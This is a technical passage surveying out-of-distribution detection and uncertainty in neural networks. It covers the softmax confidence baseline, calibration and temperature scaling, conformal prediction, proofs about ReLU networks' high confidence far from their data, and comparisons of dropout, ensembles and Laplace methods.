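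Yet the AUROC for the same noise is 0.90, so a randomly chosen digit gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image 90% of the time. Both results can hold because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three familiar images get 99.9%, 99.8% and 99.5%, and three unfamiliar ones get 99.6%, 95% and 90%. The familiar image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89, but the average confidence on the unfamiliar images is still about 95%.

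Using the ranking requires choosing a cutoff, and a cutoff that works well for one classifier may be useless for another. The share of unfamiliar inputs also matters. If only one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, a cutoff that accepts 95% of familiar inputs will produce about fifty false alarms per thousand inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledge that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much larger than the other, and they report a second measure that accounts for the proportions.

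The weakest result, 0.61 for blogs, may be partly harmless, because the blog sentences resembled newspaper text and some of the classifier's confidence may have been justified. If a classifier still works on text from a new source, a detector that flags all of that text would be a nuisance.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also improved on their baseline by adding a module that reconstructs the input from the network's internal values and learns to tell clean examples from distorted ones. For the digit classifier, this raised the average AUROC over five kinds of unfamiliar input from 0.93 to 1.00. The module's training data included blurred, rotated and noisy digits, so it had learned from abnormal inputs, though not the ones in the test.

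### What became of the baseline

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits this work with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and says the baseline was still not easy to beat. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) was an early improvement. It reports cutting the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%, at a cutoff that accepts 95% of familiar ones. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) later linked the lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs to a broader tendency for networks' outputs to drift towards a constant answer.

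These detectors have done worse on harder tests. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 ImageNet test images whose official labels were wrong and which show something outside the 1,000 classes. These images are difficult because they were selected from ones that people had already mistaken for members of a known class. With eight classifiers, some much newer than those of 2016, the largest softmax probability reached an AUROC of only 0.72 to 0.76. Even the best pairing of one of these classifiers with one of 21 detectors accepted 64.4% of the images at the cutoff that accepts 95% of familiar ones. For one of the classifiers, the best detector accepted 65.0% of these images but only 1.2% of a set of plant photographs, so a detector's success depends heavily on the kind of unfamiliar image.

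Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, doubt that better scores of this sort can solve the problem. Softmax confidence measures how clearly the network favours one known label, not whether the input is unfamiliar. A cat-and-dog classifier may be confident about an aeroplane that happens to have a feature separating cats from dogs. A familiar photograph may also get low confidence, like the earlier one of a cat and a dog together. When Li and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs that had several valid labels with images of new classes, the AUROC of confidence-based scores fell to about 0.6. This is a strong objection to reading low confidence as a sign of novelty, but the baseline can still serve as a filter that takes little compute where unfamiliar inputs happen to get lower confidence.

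### Correcting the percentages

A separate line of work tried to make the percentages themselves accurate. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence p,

P(the answer is right | the confidence is p) = p

Of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. To measure how far a network departs from this, they sort its test answers into M groups by confidence. In each group they compare the average confidence with the accuracy, meaning the share of right answers. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

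ECE = (n_1/n) × |accuracy_1 − confidence_1| + … + (n_M/n) × |accuracy_M − confidence_M|

Suppose a network gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, of which 51 are right, and 40 answers with 70% confidence, of which 28 are right. The first group is 85% accurate, 10 points below its confidence, and the second is 70% accurate, which matches its confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the group's share of the answers, so it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6%.

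Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were more accurate than older ones but often worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, the old five-layer LeNet had an expected calibration error of 4.85%, while a 110-layer ResNet had 16.53% and was overconfident. Calibration error was higher in deeper and wider networks, and in those trained with a weaker penalty on large weights. They offered a plausible explanation but did not claim to have proved it. The usual training loss for an example is −log(p), where p is the probability given to the right class. Once a network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising p, for instance from 90% to 99%. A large network can keep raising its confidence on the training examples beyond what its accuracy on new examples justifies.

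Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one positive number T before softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / [exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

With logits of 5 and 0, the confidence is 99.3% at T = 1 and 92.4% at T = 2. Changing T doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Practitioners choose T to minimise the average loss on held-out examples, which takes a fraction of a second.

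| Data | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| News articles in 20 categories | Word-averaging network | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters news in 8 categories | Word-averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% |

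This is a strong result for a correction with only one adjustable number. On CIFAR-100, a correction with thousands of adjustable numbers overfitted the held-out examples and raised the ResNet's ECE to 25.49%. The Reuters classifier was already well calibrated, so there was little to improve.

Later research has supported temperature scaling more than the finding that modern networks are overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some later model families were better calibrated. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that several newer image classifiers were underconfident on familiar photographs. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of one of them, ConvNeXt, from 9.4% to 1.6%. But it could worsen calibration on heavily corrupted images. At the highest level of corruption, it raised the ECE of a model called EVA by 3.4 points.

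### Perfectly calibrated and wrong at 99%

Guo and colleagues assumed that the training, held-out and test examples all come from the same distribution. A hypothetical classifier of cats and dogs labels 1,500 familiar photographs. It assigns 99% confidence to 1,000 of them and gets 990 right, and it assigns 60% confidence to the other 500 and gets 300 right. Its accuracy matches its confidence in both groups, so its ECE on these photographs is zero.

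The network now receives 100 photographs of foxes and labels each one "dog" with 99% confidence. Every answer is wrong, but its calibration on cats and dogs is still perfect, because calibration is an average over a stated population, which here did not include foxes.

Including the foxes in the calibration data doesn't solve the problem, because recalibration cannot separate inputs that get the same outputs from the network. The classifier now has 1,100 answers at 99% confidence, of which 990, or 90%, are right. We could relabel all of these as 90% confident, and the ECE on the mixed population would again be zero. But the classifier would still be wrong about every fox, at 90% confidence, and right about 99% of the cats and dogs in the same group. Once the data no longer included foxes, 90% would be too low.

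Temperature scaling also works poorly when unfamiliar inputs have more extreme logits than familiar ones. At T = 2, a gap of 50 between two logits shrinks to 25, which still gives a confidence above 99.999%. Researchers later proved that no fixed temperature prevents high confidence far from the data in ReLU networks. Methods that average over several networks, such as dropout and ensembles, at least use information that a single list of probabilities lacks.

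### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction, which dates from the late 1990s, replaces the single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Suppose we want the set to contain the true label 90% of the time, and we have 99 held-out photographs of cats and dogs. We score each photograph as 1 minus the probability the network gave to the true label, so a higher score means a worse prediction. We take the 90th smallest score, say 0.7, as the cutoff. For a new photograph, the set contains every label whose score is at most 0.7, so a 60/40 split yields both labels and a 95/5 split yields one. The guarantee requires the old and new examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability stays the same if we reorder them. As *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) points out, this is a weaker condition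 than independent draws from one distribution. If it holds, the score of the new photograph's true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking (ignoring ties), so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This is true even if the network is badly calibrated, though the sets may then be large. But a photograph of a fox is not exchangeable with the held-out cats and dogs, so the guarantee does not apply. Its set may be "dog" alone, and no set of these two labels can contain the right answer.

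Coverage, like calibration, is also an average over inputs, which is why *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) gives the theorem under the name "marginal coverage". A method with 90% coverage overall could cover 95% of common cases and far fewer of the rare ones. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) shows that valid sets exist even without exchangeability, for any joint distribution of old and new data. Computing them generally requires knowing how the new data differ from the old, which is unknown when the input's source is unknown.

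## 2018 to 2020: proofs about ReLU networks far from their data

By 2017 researchers had collected many cases of high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Each case came from a particular trained network, so better training might have fixed the problem. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that this high confidence follows from the way ReLU classifiers are built. Multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence in one class arbitrarily close to 100%. The proof assumes a mild condition on the weights but nothing about how the network was trained.

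### Linear pieces that extend to infinity

A ReLU unit is either on, and passes its weighted sum along unchanged, or off, and outputs zero. Once we know which units are on for an input, the rest of the computation only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds. The logits are then

f(x) = V·x + a

where the matrix V has one row per class and a holds one constant per class. The same V and a apply to every input that switches on the same units. These inputs form a linear region with flat sides. The region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N on-off patterns, so it has finitely many regions. The same description covers convolutional layers, skip connections, max and average pooling, and leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero.

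A network with one input and two hidden units is small enough to write out in full. Let the gap between its logits for classes A and B be

gap = 2·max(0, x) − 0.5·max(0, x − 1) − 0.3

| Region | Units that are on | Gap between the logits |
|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | none | −0.3 |
| x from 0 to 1 | one | 2x − 0.3 |
| x above 1 | both | 1.5x + 0.2 |

Suppose the training examples lie between −1 and 2. At x = 2 the gap is 3.2, and softmax gives class A a probability of 96%. At x = 10, far from any training example, the gap is 15.2 and the probability is about 99.999975%. The network computes both gaps from the line 1.5x + 0.2, which training fitted to the examples between 1 and 2.

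### The proof in three steps

The proof for any ReLU network multiplies an input x by a growing number α, so the points αx move along a straight ray from the origin. The ray can't return to a linear region it has left, because the region is convex and would have to contain the stretch in between. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.

Inside that last region, the logit of class k is α·(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is the class's row of V. The gap between classes k and l is therefore

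α·(v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l)

The second part is constant and the first grows in proportion to α. Let k be the class with the largest v_k·x. As α increases, class k's lead over every other class grows without limit.

Finally, we can write the confidence in class k as

1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−gap) over the other classes)

Every gap goes to infinity, so every exponential goes to zero and the confidence goes to 1.

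The theorem requires the weights to be such that no two classes have identical rows of V in the region, because the gap between their scores would then stay constant along the ray. Even with different rows, two classes can tie for the fastest-growing score in special directions, such as one parallel to the boundary between them. These directions take up no volume in the space of inputs, which is why the theorem applies to "almost any" input.

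The small network breaks the condition for negative x, where both units are off. The gap stays at −0.3 there, and class B gets 57% however far out the input lies. This is much less likely in a larger network. With one hidden layer of 64 units and random starting weights, the chance that every unit switches off in a given direction is 1 in 2^64, although training could change that. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine identical rows in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway. Identical rows in every outer region would prevent the problem, but the researchers consider it completely open how training could produce them.

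The theorem does not imply that the confident answer is wrong. If class A is the right answer for every x above 0.15, the small network is right at x = 10. But the network is more confident there than at x = 2, where examples support its answer.

### Why adjusting the output does not help

Temperature scaling divides the gap by a fixed number T, so a gap that grows without limit still does after scaling. With T = 10, the small network's confidence at x = 10 falls to 82%, but at x = 100 it is still above 99.9999%. Scaling moves the overconfidence about ten times further out without removing it. It also cuts the confidence at x = 2, where the network has data, from 96% to 58%.

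A reject option, which withholds answers below some confidence, fails for a similar reason. With a cutoff of 95%, the small network would withhold its answer at x = 1, where its confidence is 85%, but give one at x = 10. The cutoff rejects familiar inputs near the class boundary and accepts distant ones.

One could instead reject inputs whose gap is larger than any in the training data. This rule would catch x = 10, so Hein and colleagues go a little too far in claiming that methods working on the output cannot identify such inputs, if "output" includes the raw logits. But the rule would miss x = −1,000, where the gap is −0.3, the same as at x = −1. In a network with many inputs, the gap also grows slowly in directions where two classes nearly tie, so a distant input can have a gap typical of the training data.

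### Radial units return to an equal split

Other classifiers do lose their confidence far from the data. A radial basis function network computes the logit of class k as

f_k(x) = the sum over training points x_l of α_kl·exp(−γ·‖x − x_l‖²)

where ‖x − x_l‖ is the distance from x to the training point x_l, and γ controls how quickly that point's influence fades. The units resemble the ones Kramer recommended for fault diagnosis. Far from every training point, all the logits approach zero, so the probabilities approach an equal split.

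Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training point, K the number of classes, and α the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. The gap between any two logits is at most α·exp(−γr²). Every probability is therefore within ε of 1/K once

r² ≥ (1/γ)·log(α / log(1 + Kε))

With two classes, γ = 1 and α = 20, both probabilities lie between 49% and 51% for any input more than 2.63 from the nearest training point. Beyond 3.04, they lie between 49.9% and 50.1%.

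This shows that classifiers need not be confident far from the data. The drawback is a dependence on distance, and the distance between the raw pixels of two images is a poor guide to how alike they are. Hein and colleagues said that getting a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks was a very important open problem.

### Training on noise: CEDA and ACET

Meanwhile they tried to lower the confidence on strange images through training. Their simpler method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds noise images Z to the training set and penalises confidence on them. The loss is

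average of −log p(right class) over the training examples + λ × average of log(largest probability) over the noise images

With ten classes, the added term is lowest when every class gets a probability of 10%. They set λ to 1 and filled half of each training batch with noise images. Half of the noise images had random pixels, and the other half were training images with shuffled pixels. They then blurred all the noise images and restored the contrast.

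The other method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), tries to find the image near each noise image on which the network is most confident. Before each update, a 40-step search changes every pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to raise the network's confidence. Training then lowers the confidence on the resulting image. This resembles the earlier attempts to breed fooling images and retrain on them, but ACET runs a new search at every training step.

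Hein and colleagues trained networks on MNIST (digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives their average confidence on unfamiliar images. "Worst-case noise" comes from a longer search of 200 steps.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Clothing | 65.4% | 37.3% | 23.9% |
| MNIST digits | Handwritten letters | 82.1% | 78.7% | 75.2% |
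| House numbers | Classrooms | 72.2% | 36.4% | 14.8% |
| House numbers | Worst-case noise | 100.0% | 94.6% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-case noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 57.0% | 29.0% | 23.4% |

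The methods did little harm to performance on familiar images. On CIFAR-10, ACET left the average confidence on test images at about 95% and lowered the error rate from 8.87% to 8.44%. On MNIST, the error rate rose slightly, from 0.51% to 0.66%.

Training on noise lowered the networks' confidence even on images of clothing and house numbers, which were not in their training data. But it did not lower the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on CIFAR-100 or on photographs of classrooms. These photographs have the same kind of structure as the training images, and many of them simply show objects of new classes. CEDA's failure on worst-case noise also shows that a network with low confidence on a sample of noise images can still be confident on images very close to them.

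The high confidence on letters is partly harmless, since a handwritten "o" can look exactly like a zero. Photographs are a clearer test for a digit classifier because they look nothing like digits. The *Supplement to “Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions”* lists the highest confidence on grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs as 99.60% for the ordinary network and 40.41% for the ACET network.

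The theorem still applies to both methods, because both produce ReLU networks. Hein and colleagues checked this by scaling up 10,000 images of random noise until the confidence reached 99.9%, which it did every time. For CIFAR-10, the median scaling factor needed was 8.1 after ordinary training and 45.3 after ACET. For CIFAR-100, it was 9.9 in both cases. For MNIST, ACET raised it from 1.5 to about 3 × 10^15, which is finite but far larger than any scaling that would occur in practice.

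### A ReLU classifier that does lose its confidence

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, solved the open problem by adding a second component. Like Bishop, they estimated how common an input is, but they built that estimate into the classifier's probabilities. They used two density models, one for familiar inputs and a broader one for everything else. With M classes, the probability of class y is

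p(y | x) = [p_net(y | x)·p_in(x) + (λ/M)·p_out(x)] / [p_in(x) + λ·p_out(x)]

where p_net is the ReLU network's softmax output, p_in and p_out are the two densities, and λ is the assumed ratio of unfamiliar to familiar inputs. Where p_in is much larger than p_out, the result is close to the network's own answer. Where it is much smaller, the result is close to an equal split.

Each density is a sum of bell-shaped curves. If every curve in the broader model is wider than every curve in the familiar one, p_in falls faster than p_out and eventually becomes negligible by comparison. Suppose each model is a single curve centred at zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for the familiar model and 3 for the broader one, and λ is 1. The network's answer then has a weight of 75% at the centre, 34% at a distance of 2, and less than 0.005% at a distance of 5. A network confidence of 99% at a distance of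 2 becomes 66%. At a distance of 5, even a confidence of 100% becomes 50.002%.

The formula also gives an upper limit on confidence everywhere in a neighbourhood of an input. Meinke and Hein used this to find neighbourhoods of noise images where their classifier's confidence could never exceed 1.1 times an equal split among the classes. They then searched the same neighbourhoods for images that fooled other detectors. Every other detector failed on at least one data set by rating some noise image as more familiar than a typical real one.

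This guarantee holds only for inputs that are distant by the chosen measure, so it doesn't cover a fox that resembles the dogs in the training set. The method also needs unfamiliar images to fit the broader density, and Meinke and Hein used a collection of 80 million small pictures for this. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) gets a similar guarantee of falling confidence by combining the classifier with a second ReLU network that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

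### Bounded pixels and unbounded time

The theorem concerns inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values lie in a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, so an image multiplied by 45 is no longer a valid image. The ray may leave the range of valid images long before it reaches its last linear region, so the theorem doesn't explain why a classifier is confident about a particular unfamiliar photograph.

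The construction can still produce confident mistakes on valid images. Hein and colleagues took the scaled noise images and set every pixel above 1 back to 1. Networks with ordinary training still gave more than 95% confidence on between 98.7% and 99.9% of these images. After ACET, the share was 50.2% for the house-number network and at most 3.4% for the others. The comparison is rough because the scaling factor differed between networks. The images are also odd: with a factor of 28, the median for house numbers after ordinary training, about 96% of random pixels reach the upper limit, which leaves an almost white image with dark specks.

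Other kinds of input do grow. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, predict the stage of a patient's illness from a brain scan and the date. The scan stays within its usual range while the date moves further from the training period. Hoffmann and Klein extend the theorem to this case by holding the scan fixed. Its contribution to each unit in the first layer is then a constant, so the network can be treated as a smaller ReLU network whose only input is time, and the theorem applies to that network. The argument requires the class logits to change with time at different rates, because if the output didn't depend on the date, the confidence would never change.

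Hoffmann and Klein trained on scans from 2005 to 2008 and tested on later scans of patients from the same study. An ordinary ReLU classifier had a calibration error of 0.10 within the training period, 0.52 on scans from 2016 to 2022, and 0.55 on scans from 2023 to 2025. The last figure comes from only 11 scans. We also can't attribute the whole increase to the effect the theorem describes, because the classifier became much less accurate too, and patients and scanners may have changed. In a simulation, which gives cleaner evidence, a network that also used each patient's history had a calibration error of 0.64 outside the training period and put nearly all the probability on one class. Averaging over plausible weights in the last layer cut the error to 0.39.

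### How soon the function becomes linear

A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, so it eventually becomes linear along any ray, but this might happen only very far out. Xu and colleagues asked what networks trained by gradient descent do just outside their data. Their networks predicted a number and were trained with squared error loss.

Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer in the limit of infinite width, where the neural tangent kernel describes training exactly. Along any direction from the origin, the slope of the network's output approaches a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. The remaining error in the slope at distance t is O(1/t), so doubling the distance roughly halves it.

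The rate depends on how many hidden units have yet to switch on or off. Each unit adds a constant to its weighted sum, and this constant matters less relative to the input as the distance from the origin grows. With random weights, about 25% of the units have yet to switch at a distance of 1, 3% at a distance of 10 and 0.3% at a distance of 100. The slope hardly changes once almost no units are left to switch.

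Xu and colleagues then checked ordinary networks with two or four layers and widths from 64 to 512, trained on quadratic, cosine, square-root and absolute-value functions in more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each trained network, they picked 5,000 random directions and took 100 predictions along each, starting at the edge of the training data. They fitted a straight line to the predictions in each direction and computed R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. R² exceeded 0.99 in more than 96% of the fits.

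So networks of realistic size usually become almost linear close to their data. But the 100 predictions cover a range about ten times as long as the training range, so R² can be high even if the function bends slightly near the edge. The theorem and the experiments also concern squared error, so they make it plausible, but don't prove, that a classifier's logit gaps start growing steadily soon after the data end.

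For a curved function, this behaviour produces errors that grow with distance from the training data. Suppose a network learns x² from examples between −3 and 3 and continues along the tangent at 3, which is the line 6x − 9. At x = 4 it predicts 15 instead of 16, and at x = 10 it predicts 51 instead of 100, but nothing in its output shows that the second prediction is much worse.

### When a straight line is the right answer

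If the true relation is linear, continuing in a straight line may be exactly right. Xu and colleagues proved that whether it is depends on the directions the training data cover. Their wide network learns a linear function of d inputs perfectly, at any distance, from only 2d examples if these are one point along each of d perpendicular directions and the opposite of each point.

An ordinary linear model needs only d examples. The ReLU network needs more because it can have a different slope on each side of the origin. With one input, it could compute w1·max(0, x) + w2·max(0, −x). An example at x = 1 determines only w1, so the network also needs an example at x = −1 to determine w2. The two-weight model from the beginning would need only one more example, at (0, 1), in addition to the one at (1, 0). The ReLU network would also need examples at (−1, 0) and (0, −1).

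People rarely choose training data this carefully, so Xu and colleagues also proved a version of the result for random samples. If the training distribution includes points in every direction from the origin, the network's predictions converge to the true linear function as the number of examples grows. In their experiments, networks extrapolated linear functions well when the training data surrounded the origin, but made much larger errors when one input was constant in training or some inputs were always positive.

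Real data often have such gaps. Xu and colleagues give the example of a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts. No photo shows a camel in a meadow, so the data don't determine how the network should respond to one.

For some nonlinear tasks, designers can build the nonlinear step into the network's architecture and leave only a linear part to learn. Xu and colleagues tried this with graph neural networks, which process points joined by links, on the task of finding the largest number of links at any one point. They proved that the usual design, which adds up the results from all points, cannot extrapolate on this task. With suitable training graphs, a design that takes the maximum instead could extrapolate from graphs of 20 to 30 points to graphs of 50 to 100. This worked because whoever chose the maximum already understood the task.

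### Networks that are not made of straight pieces

The limits are different for other kinds of unit. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) proved that a network of tanh units, which level off at −1 and 1, approaches a constant output as its input moves farther out in any direction. Armstrong had expected much the same in 1993 for a network taught the cosine. If a classifier's logits level off, so does its confidence, possibly at a high value. For example, if its two logits level off at 8 and 1, its confidence levels off at 99.9%.

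Ziyin and colleagues proposed a unit that computes x + sin²(x). A network of these units continued a sine wave well beyond its training data, with the right frequency and a slightly wrong amplitude. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when their units resemble the target function. However, networks of units that square their input extrapolated a quadratic function well with two layers but not with four, where repeated squaring produces higher powers.

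Many current networks use smooth relatives of ReLU, and a network does not always behave like a single one of its units. A GELU unit grows on one side and levels off on the other, but Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured networks of GELU units that grew on both sides.

Many modern architectures also contain layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread. If the input becomes a million times larger, the rescaling removes nearly all of the increase. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied infinitely wide networks trained with squared error. They showed that without layer normalisation, the average prediction over random starting weights grows without limit for some training sets. With a single normalisation layer anywhere in the network, that average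 stays within a fixed bound for every training set and every input.

The bound depends on training as well as architecture. Ziomek and colleagues also proved that a network with layer normalisation can fit the training data perfectly and still have unbounded outputs if one chooses its weights freely instead of training them by gradient descent. In their experiments with ordinary networks, one normalisation layer was enough to make the output level off soon after the data ended, even when the true function was a straight line, which the network without normalisation continued.

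In a classifier, bounded logits would still allow high confidence, as they do with tanh units.

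## 2019 to 2021: what averaging over many networks repairs

The proofs about ReLU networks all concern a single setting of the weights. In 1992, MacKay and Neal had proposed averaging over many settings, but their methods required too much computation for large networks. Methods that needed less computation appeared between 2015 and 2017. Researchers then measured how much averaging helps on unfamiliar inputs and proved some of its limits.

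### Ways to get many networks cheaply

Dropout, which switches off units at random, began as a way to prevent overfitting, and people normally turn it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. Each pass through the network then uses a different random subset of the units, so the same input gives slightly different outputs. The prediction is the average output over many passes, as with Neal's sampled networks, and the spread of the outputs is the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

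Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout is approximate Bayesian inference. It replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, in which each weight is close to either its trained value or zero.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) trains several networks with the same architecture from different random starting weights and averages their predicted probabilities. The paper presents this as a non-Bayesian method, with no explicit prior or posterior.

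The Laplace approximation, which MacKay used in 1992, puts a normal distribution around the trained weights based on the curvature of the loss. To make it practical for large networks, researchers simplify the matrix of curvatures or apply the method only to the last layer. A last layer with 512 features and 10 classes has 5,120 weights, so its full matrix takes only about 105 megabytes.

These methods can give very different estimates of which answers are uncertain. In the two-weight model w1·x1 + w2·x2, one training example at (1, 0) determines the answer for (5, 0) but not for (0, 5). The table gives the standard deviation of the answers under each method.

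| Method | Query (5, 0) | Query (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace, with the prior and noise used earlier | 0.5 | 5 |
| Ensemble, starting weights with standard deviation 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Ensemble, with a small penalty on the weights | 0 | 0 |
| Dropout of 20% of the inputs, with a small penalty | 2 | 0 |

Laplace is exact here because the posterior is normal. The ensemble without a penalty gets its 5 entirely from the spread of the starting weights. Dropout ranks the two queries in the wrong order. The penalty shrinks w2 to zero, so dropping x2 does not change the output. For (5, 0), a fifth of the passes drop x1 and return 0 while the others return 5, and more examples along x1 would not reduce that spread. Large networks have many units between input and output, so they may do better, but the example shows that the spread of dropout passes need not reflect missing data.

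### Unfamiliar rooms and a shortage of training photographs

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, tested whether dropout can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. One network estimated the distance to each point in a photograph, and another gave each pixel of a street scene a label such as road or car. Kendall and Gal estimated epistemic uncertainty from 50 dropout passes and aleatoric uncertainty from an extra output trained to predict the noise. They then varied the amount of training data and tested the networks on photographs of indoor rooms, which neither network had seen in training.

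| Task and training data | Test photographs | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, a quarter of the data | Familiar | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Depth, all the data | Familiar | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Depth, a quarter of the data | Indoor rooms | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| Depth, all the data | Indoor rooms | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Labelling, a quarter of the data | Familiar | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Labelling, all the data | Familiar | 0.111 | 1.36 |
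| Labelling, a quarter of the data | Indoor rooms | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| Labelling, all the data | Indoor rooms | 0.264 | 11.8 |

The two tasks use different units, so only comparisons within a task make sense. With all the training data, epistemic uncertainty for depth was 1.8 times as high in the indoor rooms as on familiar photographs, and for labelling it was 8.7 times as high. It also fell as the training set grew, at least on familiar photographs. A good measure of missing knowledge should behave in both of these ways.

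Kendall and Gal conclude that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data. Their depth results support this, but in the labelling task aleatoric uncertainty rose from 0.111 to 0.264. The network estimates this uncertainty as an extra output, which it also has to extrapolate on unfamiliar data.

The size of the epistemic figure is also hard to interpret. The depth network trained on a quarter of the data scored 7.73 on familiar photographs, while the one trained on all of it scored only 4.87 in unfamiliar rooms, so a cutoff chosen for one would not suit the other. Training on more outdoor photographs also cut the depth network's uncertainty about indoor rooms by two thirds. That drop might be justified if the network learned something from them that applies indoors, but the experiment did not measure its errors there.

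### A benchmark with growing corruption

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared these methods on much larger tasks. They tested an ordinary network, temperature scaling, dropout, ensembles of ten networks and stochastic variational inference, which learns a mean and a variance for every weight. They also tested dropout and variational inference applied to the last layer alone. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they corrupted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions didn't change the correct labels, so they could still measure calibration.

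The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) over all the corrupted versions. The upper quartile is the value that a quarter of the versions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
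| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| Variational inference | 6.4% | 18.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Last-layer dropout | 13.6% | 29.2% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Last-layer variational inference | 13.5% | 27.5% | 10.6% | 14.8% |

Ensembles did best overall, and their advantage was largest under heavy corruption. Averaging lowers confidence where the members disagree. If seven of ten networks give class A 95% and the other three give it 5%, the average is 68%. To check whether the ensemble did better simply because it had more weights, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks, but this did not help under medium or heavy corruption. Five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles, though they take five times the computation and storage of one.

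Every method got worse as the corruption increased. For ensembles on CIFAR-10, ECE ranged from 3.1% at the lower quartile to 11.0% at the upper quartile. The ranking also varied between tasks. Variational inference did best on rotated and shifted MNIST digits but was hard to train on larger problems. In a test on 37 million online advertisements, with some categories replaced at random, the median ECE was 10.0% for the ensemble, 9.7% for the ordinary network and 8.5% for dropout. The ensemble's probabilities still had the lowest squared error for most levels of replacement.

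In another test, classifiers trained on DNA from ten classes of bacteria were also given sequences from sixty new classes, for which the only good response was low confidence. Ensembles again did best, but they were often confident about the new bacteria too, and fewer than 65% of their answers with at least 90% confidence were right.

### When the members share an error

Corrupted photographs still resemble the training photographs. In *Deeply Uncertain*, Caldeira and Nord (2020) tested inputs further from the training data, on a problem with a known answer. Their networks estimated the acceleration of gravity from a pendulum's length and ten noisy measurements of its period. In training, the true acceleration lay between 5 and 15 metres per second squared.

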